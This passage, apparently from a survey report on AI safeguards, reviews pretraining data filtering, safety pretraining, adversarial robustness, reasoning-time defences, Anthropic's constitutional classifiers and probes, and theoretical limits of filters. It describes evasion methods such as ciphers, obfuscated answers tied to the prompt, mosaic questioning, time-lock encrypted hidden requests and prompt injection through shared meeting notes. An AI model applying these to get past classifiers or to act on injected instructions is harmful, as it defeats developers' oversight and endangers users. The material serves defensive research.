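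The two safeguards also complemented each other against prompts that supplied no new facts. Filtering did better than circuit breaking against an automated search for a universal attack string but worse against prompts that contained 16 worked examples. A model with both safeguards also resisted the worked examples. The researchers also mixed false biology into the training data to misinform the models, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores.

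### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous parts, and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the marker.

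The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect of filtering grew with size. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse outside biology and medicine.

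A model that knows little about a dangerous subject might be harder to train to refuse questions about it, since it may need to recognise the subject first. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. After token removal, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. That would not help it distinguish a dangerous branch of medicine from a safe one if it knew neither.

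Results on real dangerous knowledge have been more modest. In Anthropic's filtering experiment, a mid-sized model's score on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the trend with size holds for protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. Developers usually release these models' weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering reduced skill with viral proteins more in the larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the correlation between the unfiltered model's predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest,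 compared with 0.071 for the filtered model. The filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally with size on other proteins. However, a single family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. It cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 even at 3 billion parameters. Larger models are not clearly harder to restore when the fine-tuning is measured as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with model size, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

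A filter only takes text away, and the model may still learn some of the unwanted subject from what remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore use some of the removed text to push the model in the opposite direction. After every 50 ordinary updates, the program makes one update that raises the model's loss on medical documents. In simplified form it is

θ ← θ + *c* × η × ∇*L*<sub>medical</sub>(θ)

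Here θ is the weights, η is the ordinary learning rate, ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *c* sets the strength of the push. Ordinary training uses a minus sign instead of the plus.

The table gives the amount of medical text, in millions of tokens, that an attacker needs to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. After pretraining, the unlearning method, RMU, trains an already filtered model to respond to medical text with random internal activations.

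| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplies the attacker's work by 20, while late unlearning multiplies it by only 1.5. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 16 novels, and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. These figures are also far below the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Different measures of success probably explain part of the gap, because a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer expert questions. On medical questions, the suppressed models scored lower than the document-filtered ones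 throughout a longer attack, but by its end they scored no lower than the token-filtered ones.

Even when filtering works, it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, although a vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask about virology. Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument for this reason. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) confine each sensitive subject to its own module during pretraining, so that the developer can later switch the module on or off. With four such subjects, they could set a single 800-million-parameter model to match any of five separately filtered models. A developer could keep the modules for trusted users and leave them out of a public release. The work is preliminary, and Roland and colleagues state that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

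### Teaching behaviour during pretraining

Filtering has worked less well against behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as abuse or a general willingness to comply. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach good behaviour from the start. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then used another language model to rewrite mildly harmful passages so that they explained the risks or the history. This produced 100 billion tokens of new text. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and then into articles that draw a moral lesson. They marked the remaining harmful text with a special warning tag.

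The models had 1.7 billion parameters and all received the same post-training, which included some examples of refusals. Nearly all of them then refused the harmful requests in four standard lists. Differences appeared after a further round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
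| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

With the warning tags as well, the rate fell to about 8%. The tags also allow the program to choose words differently. At each step, it can drop the half of the candidate continuations that are most likely, according to the model's predictions, to lead to a warning tag. This helps protect a hosted model, but anyone who runs the weights can turn it off.

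The experiment is some of the best evidence that pretraining matters, because models with the same post-training and the same seemingly perfect scores turned out to differ a great deal. It doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the safer models had also seen far more text about safety than any normal post-training would include. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during post-training, the rate was about 30%, compared with 8% for early tagging. But the 8% figure matches the result for the full recipe, so the other new data probably contributed to the difference. School mathematics is also an accidental threat, and an attacker would choose more damaging data.

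Training only on harmless text made the model easier to exploit. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar when they tested a version of Maini and colleagues' model whose only treatment was removing harmful text from its training data. It resisted deliberate fine-tuning only slightly better than the ordinary model and was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. This distinction fits both sets of experiments, but they differ in so many other ways that it remains a hypothesis.

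Introducing safety data partway through pretraining can work better than including it from the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the same size, trained on the same kinds of data. Training used only harmless text until safety data was introduced after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started safety data at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained without it was the least safe. Starting at 20% or 60% also gave more resistance to an automated search for attack strings, run separately on each model. Starting at 0% was best only when text generation was guided by the warning tags.

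Glarou and Jaggi's results support the same conclusion. Suppression that started late in pretraining was harder to undo than suppression from the beginning. In their 521-million-parameter model, however, starting immediately kept about 85% of the late start's resistance to being undone and did less damage to neighbouring knowledge. They suggest that a model must learn to tell medicine from biology before training can suppress one without harming the other. Both studies support intervening before post-training, but neither supports the idea that robustness has to be present from the first step.

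### Size and the cost of attack

A larger model may understand its safety training better, but it also understands more kinds of attack. For example, GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured the net effect of size in two families of open-weight models, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Classification tasks have clear right answers, so scoring them did not depend on an unreliable grader. Without specific safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust.

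With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more compute to process that the total compute was higher. Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly as they used more compute, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained.

The important comparison is how fast the attacker's computing needs rise with the defender's. Suppose a developer doubles the computing used for adversarial training. If the attacker then needs twice as much computing to succeed as often as before, neither side gains. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the attacker needed less than twice as much at every model size tested. The balance did shift towards the defender as models grew, and they think that large enough models might eventually give the defender the advantage. This is an extrapolation from models far smaller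 than the leading commercial ones. Even if the attacker's computing needs grow more slowly than the defender's, adversarial training can still put success out of reach for an attacker with a fixed amount of computing.

Comparisons of chat models from different developers can't easily isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in other ways too. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, known jailbreaks did little extra harm to the five largest systems, but those systems also differed in their safety training. Niloy and Rahaman found no significant link between size and robustness across seven models, but that sample is too small to rule one out. Testing models of different sizes with the same data and safety training, each against an attacker who adapts to it, would give better evidence.

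### Time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can use more or less computation on these steps without any change to their weights. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, trains models to reason about safety rules in these steps. The developer gives a model the written rules and has it reason about which ones apply to a request. The developer then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the best reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that is given the rules. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests.

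Deliberative alignment could address mismatched generalisation. For example, when a customer asks the bookshop's assistant for the murderer's letter of apology, the assistant can work out before it starts to write that the signature would reveal the ending. Developers still add this robustness late, through training that follows pretraining.

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI examined the effect of reasoning time in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without adversarially training them for the tasks tested. The attacks included instructions hidden in web pages, prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour, automated searches and attempts by human red-teamers. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased.

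Extra reasoning time helped most when the right behaviour was clear, as in an arithmetic problem with a stray instruction to give some other answer. It helped less with requests for dangerous information. There, an attacker could look for a wording that the rules arguably allowed, and thinking longer doesn't make an ambiguous rule clearer. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself, by getting a model to think too little or to spend its time on unproductive thoughts.

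Wu, Xiang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion later in 2025, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, on prompt injection, attempts to extract secret text from the prompt, and harmful requests. They too found that longer reasoning could help when they judged only the final answers. But longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when they assumed that the attacker could also read it.

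This is partly because small risks add up, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If each token of reasoning independently had a 0.1% chance of revealing something it shouldn't, 1,000 tokens would leak something 63% of the time. The bookshop's assistant might reason that the murderer is the vicar, that customers mustn't find out, and that it should therefore decline to answer. Its final answer would reveal nothing, but anyone who could read the reasoning would learn who the murderer is.

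The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. OpenAI counted an attack as successful if it changed the final output, and its products hid the full reasoning. Wu and colleagues added an attacker who can see the reasoning as well as the output, as is normally possible with an open-weight model. Whoever runs such a model can also cut its reasoning short. Hiding the reasoning only partly protects hosted models, because attackers may trick a model into repeating it, and an agent that uses tools while it reasons can do damage before it reaches a final answer.

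Neither paper establishes how well reasoning protects a model against a strong attacker who adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search usually defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, which are both reasoning models, but they didn't vary the reasoning time, so the attacks might have been even easier without reasoning. Li and colleagues' work on hidden refusals suggests that training a model to reason can make it refuse less. A model probably gains most from extra reasoning time when its training has taught it to use that time to check the request against its rules.

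## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A developer can also use a separate model, called a safeguard classifier, to check conversations. The classifier estimates how likely a conversation is to contain forbidden material, and the system blocks it if the estimate is too high. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesign. Most of the results below are therefore Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

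### From written rules to training data

The system starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, making or spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows help with school chemistry, cleaning products and cooking chemistry. The allowed list limits false refusals, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to flag all chemistry.

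The bookshop could write a constitution too. It would forbid revealing the murderer, even through hints, and allow talk about the detective, the setting and the author's other books. Anthropic's method then turns the rules into training data:

1. A language model with no training to refuse writes questions about every item on both lists, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
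2. Programs reword the examples, translate them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
3. A language model that has descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes new attacks.
4. The developer adds harmless questions collected from contractors and fine-tunes language models to tell the two groups apart.

If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate fresh data without collecting examples by hand. Sharma and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning on successful attacks to remove harmful behaviour, but in their early experiments the training did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. A classifier may be easier to train because it has only one task and does not have to be helpful or follow the user's instructions. It therefore avoids some of the competing objectives Wei and colleagues described.

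### One exchange from start to finish

The first generation has an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier for answers. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant for the murderer's letter of apology. The input classifier scores the request and would end the exchange if the score were above a set threshold, but the request passes because it mentions no name or ending.

The output classifier updates its score after every token the assistant writes. "Dear Mrs Hale, I am sorry for your loss" scores low. When the letter reaches "I should never have asked him up to the bell tower", the score crosses the threshold and the answer stops, so the customer has seen a few sentences but not the name in the signature.

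To stop an answer early, the output classifier has to predict from each partial answer whether the complete one will be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens with the label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

*L* = λ × *L*<sub>text</sub> + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The sum runs over *k* = 1 to *T*, and *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the estimated probability of harm after *k* tokens. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log *p*<sub>*k*</sub> for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. *L*<sub>text</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. During training, the program gradually replaces *p*<sub>*k*</sub> with the highest estimate so far, because in use a single high score ends the answer.

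Stopping an answer is useful only if it happens before the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues cut off blocked answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them and had a language model check the text before the cut. That text was harmful in 1.17% of about 10,000 attacks.

The two classifiers also compensate for each other's weaknesses. An output classifier cannot evaluate an answer written in a private code, so the input classifier learns to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

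### Results from 2025

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all ten set questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, but none of their 113 reports met that standard for all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

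In tests on a sample of the contest's prompts, the classifiers stopped far more attacks than the model's own refusals did. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one with ordinary safety training. With the input classifier the rate fell to 2%, and with both classifiers it fell to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low, probably because contestants had already softened their questions to get past the classifiers, which left a safety-trained model less to refuse.

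A more practical version used smaller classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

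This static test used only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, which partly explains the high starting rate. Sharma and colleagues also set the thresholds to catch as many of their jailbreak examples as possible within a limit on false refusals, so the 4.4% may be slightly optimistic.

Anthropic then opened a similar system to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. By the end, four participants had, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. The most successful methods were ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection.

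Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have trouble judging, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have repaired them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker may not need to repeat the search, because a universal jailbreak that took the public thousands of hours to find could take minutes to copy.

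### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in screening prompts and answers separately. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request across harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only alongside the prompt. Suppose a customer gives each character in the novel the name of a flower and asks for a poem about the culprit's flower. The output classifier can't detect that a poem about a tulip reveals the culprit, because the prompt that links the two isn't part of its input.

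Disguising an attack also makes the model less capable. One such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two scores because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

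Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then follows the answer with the prompt in its context. Its input would include both the list of flowers and the poem. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

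Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 in the earlier design and two in the exchange classifier, though they sent about three times as many queries to the earlier design. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' reports. One of the two in the exchange classifier worked on all eight and took 100 hours.

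### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing. A cascade runs a small classifier on everything and a larger one only on what the small one flags. In Anthropic's cascade, the small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one and flags about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

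1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. It can be made oversensitive because the user gets a refusal only if the second stage also flags the exchange. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

The drawback is that the larger classifier never screens an attack that the small one misses. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade, but none got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded one. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty contest that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand the most capable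 attackers.

### A probe on the model's own activations

The last change replaces the small classifier with something far cheaper. A linear probe reuses the activations that the main model computes as it writes. It multiplies each one by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p*(harmful | first *t* tokens) = σ(*W* · ψ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*)

Here ψ<sub>*t*</sub> lists the activations at token *t* from all the model's layers. *W* holds one weight per activation, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, not the main model.

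For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that reacted to individual tokens would raise many false alarms, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the score over the latest *M* = 16 tokens:

*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1/*M*) × Σ (*W* · ψ<sub>*t*−*k*</sub> + *b*), for *k* = 0 to *M* − 1

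If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each, the 8 alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 scores is about −1.4, which means a probability of about 20%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

A second problem comes from the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. A harmless letter of condolence and the murderer's letter of apology may both open with "Dear Mrs Hale, I am sorry for your loss". If training penalised mistakes equally at every token, it would push the probe towards 50% on this opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the penalty at each token a weight *w*<sub>*t*</sub> that grows with the score:

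*L* = Σ *w*<sub>*t*</sub> × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>)), where *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*<sub>*s*</sub>/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every scored token *s*, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Anthropic used τ = 1. If an exchange had only two scored tokens, at −3 and +3, their weights would be 0.25% and 99.75%. The probe can therefore score the innocent opening of a harmful letter as harmless with almost no penalty, but a +3 in a harmless letter would be a false alarm that carries nearly all the weight.

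On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe caught more attacks than the small classifier and almost as many as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did better than either alone, probably because they tended to miss different attacks. These were recorded attacks, so the comparison does not show how well the probe would work against someone specifically trying to fool it.

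In the final system, the probe follows every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of their scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, or a 77% probability of harm. If the classifier gives −4 instead, the result is −0.15, or 46%. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score, but the classifier has no effect when the probe flags nothing.

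### Four systems compared

The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for the four designs. "Cost" is the computing each system needs relative to the first. The 95% intervals were calculated for this report by assuming that discoveries occur at random at a constant rate per query (a Poisson distribution).

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Rough interval | Ordinary traffic refused |
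|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute, but the fall in vulnerabilities is much less certain because all four intervals overlap. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, then given the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two together, its 198,000 queries would reveal at most one about 15% of the time. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is a little stronger. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and if they were no less vulnerable than the first, a count that low would occur only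 4% or 5% of the time.

Even these calculations are generous, because one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, so the queries are not independent trials. Anthropic also changed the guarded model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, replaced half the questions after the second system, and raised the top prize. It gave later red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria, which would have made vulnerabilities easier to find. The rates could therefore understate the improvement as easily as overstate it.

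The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the redesign for general readers, reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design, the drop is about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The final system's real advantage is that it adds little computing, roughly 1% by Anthropic's estimate.

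### False refusals in ten million requests

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in every ten million requests. The same traffic may contain far fewer real attacks. Suppose there are 100 and the system catches 95. Then 4,905 of the 5,000 refusals, or 98%, were of harmless requests. With 1,000 real attacks and the same detection rate, the share would still be 81%.

A single flag is weak evidence of harmful intent, even from a very good classifier. The older system's 0.38% would mean 38,000 additional refusals, and the prototype's 44% would mean 4.4 million.

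False refusals are also more common in some subjects than in others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of the ten million requests concerned chemistry or biology and nearly all the false refusals fell on those, about one in 20 of those requests would be blocked, and a chemistry teacher might be refused every week.

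### Why these classifiers held up better than small detectors

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past four detectors in 71% to 94% of cases. Anthropic's classifiers seem to have done far better, partly because of how they work and partly because of how Anthropic tested them.

Three of the four detectors were small text classifiers, while Anthropic fine-tunes larger, more capable language models that can follow translations, role-play and some codes. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust. Anthropic's system also screens the answer, so a successful attack has to get both the prompt and the answer past it.

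Detecting prompt injections is also a different task. Anthropic's classifiers screen for a narrow range of subjects, however the user words the request, whereas a prompt-injection detector has to determine who an instruction came from. "Send this file to Anna" is an ordinary request when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a web page.

The tests differed in at least three ways:

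- **Feedback.** With each detector's confidence score in view, Nasr and colleagues' search could tell whether a failed attempt had come closer. Anthropic's first contestants could see the system's responses, and after submitting a report they learned which answers had enough detail.
- **Goal.** Nasr and colleagues counted each scenario separately, so an attack needed to work only on the case at hand. Anthropic's headline results concern one strategy that works on a whole set of questions.
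- **Effort.** Anthropic's final system faced 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, compared with at most 800 queries per case in the automated search. That is more effort in total, but without a score to guide it.

The prototype's result depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack. In the contest against it, at least four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If one success by anyone were enough, as in Nasr and colleagues' contest, the prototype would have failed on all ten questions, even though it refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because contestants earned points with very long answers or harmless paraphrases.

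Sharma and colleagues defend the stricter goal on the ground that a novice would need reliable help with many steps. In their simplified model, a person completes each step with a probability of 95% when the answer is fully detailed and 50% when it has half the detail. They assume that attackers get full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which makes the chance per step

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

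In an illustration by Sharma and colleagues, the chance of completing all ten steps of a process falls from 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 60% without safeguards to 0.77<sup>10</sup> = 7% with them. Real people can ask again when a step fails, so the true reduction could be much smaller. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with access to a mailbox, since a single successful injection can be enough to leak a file.

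To find out how much of the difference comes from the defence, researchers would have to run the same search, with the same feedback and goal, against both kinds of classifier. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that Anthropic's classifiers are stronger, but the gap is probably smaller than in the published figures.

### What theory rules out

Several mathematical results limit what any filter can do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. A filter therefore can't recognise all malicious code. Virus scanners face the same theoretical problem and are still useful. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to real systems, as Glukhov and colleagues accept, because it assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length.

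Their second result covers answers of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and the filter sees only the answer. For any harmless answer, some code turns a forbidden text into that answer. If the user might know the code, allowing the answer risks releasing the forbidden text, so the filter must either block every answer or allow every answer.

The poem about the tulip is an everyday example of this, and the exchange classifier is a direct response to it. Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof does not cover filters that see prompts and answers together. The proof also assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes, whereas Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy when it had to disguise its answers. The filter in the proof has to block anything that could be a coded secret, while a real filter can act on how likely that is.

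Their third argument is harder to rebut. In a mosaic attack, the user asks harmless questions in separate conversations and combines the answers. A customer could ask the bookshop's assistant where each character was at midnight, one character per conversation, and then work out who had no alibi. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time would find nothing to block, because no single exchange reveals the ending. However, the attacker needs to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, which a novice may not know.

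Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, rely on the fact that a filter is normally much cheaper to run than the model it guards. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. A standard example is to compute

*r*<sup>(2<sup>*t*</sup>)</sup> mod *n*, where *n* = *p* × *q* and *p* and *q* are large primes

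Someone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to do *t* squarings in a row, starting from *r*, and extra processors don't help. A shortcut lets anyone who knows *p* and *q* finish almost at once.

The attacker sets a puzzle that takes *t* steps to solve and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request, which then looks like random digits. Programs that generate text use random digits to choose between likely words, so the attacker supplies the encrypted digits instead and produces an ordinary-looking prompt, perhaps about a bookshop's opening hours. The model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that can run for far fewer than *t* steps can't distinguish this prompt from a genuine question about opening hours.

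The theorem shows that such a model could exist if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. It does not show that any current model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Their warning matters most to a company that puts a filter around a model whose maker it doesn't trust.

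They also prove a result for filters on answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In that result, however, the harm lies in a puzzle hidden in the answer, so a person who wants usable instructions would have to be able to extract them.

These results rule out a guarantee that a filter will work, which Anthropic does not claim to offer. They don't measure how often a real filter fails or how much an attacker would have to spend to beat it. Their assumption about computing power is relevant in practice, because a large model may understand a code that a smaller classifier cannot read.

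Ball and colleagues conclude that filters cannot make a model safe without access to its internals. The linear probe has that access, so their theorem does not cover it. If the main model decodes a hidden request, its activations should contain some trace of that request, but the probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations and is not guaranteed to detect it.

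## Agent designs that limit what a deceived model can do

Filters and the models they guard can both fail, so agent developers can limit what a model can do after an attacker has deceived it.

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to email the budget to Priya, whose address is in the notes from Monday's meeting. The assistant can open any of the firm's files and send email to anyone. Everyone invited to the meeting, including people outside the firm, can edit the notes. One of them could add an instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address. A subtler attacker could replace Priya's address with their own.

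### One stream of text

NIST compares prompt injection with SQL injection, but only SQL injection has a dependable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the customer named ___", and sends the contents of the blank separately. The database therefore never treats what a visitor types as part of the command.

Language models have no equivalent. The assistant's model receives the employee's request and the meeting notes as a single sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around the notes, but the markers are also tokens, and only training makes the model treat them as a boundary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may therefore never fully solve prompt injection the way they solved SQL injection.

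He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model. He therefore recommends using ordinary software to constrain the system's actions, whatever the model outputs. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but became rare only after a decade of data leaks.

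This argument is about guarantees and doesn't settle how rare training can make the failures. Training is also difficult because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document. A model that ignores every instruction it reads in a file can't help the employee who asks it to follow the steps in a setup guide.

### Ranking instructions by source

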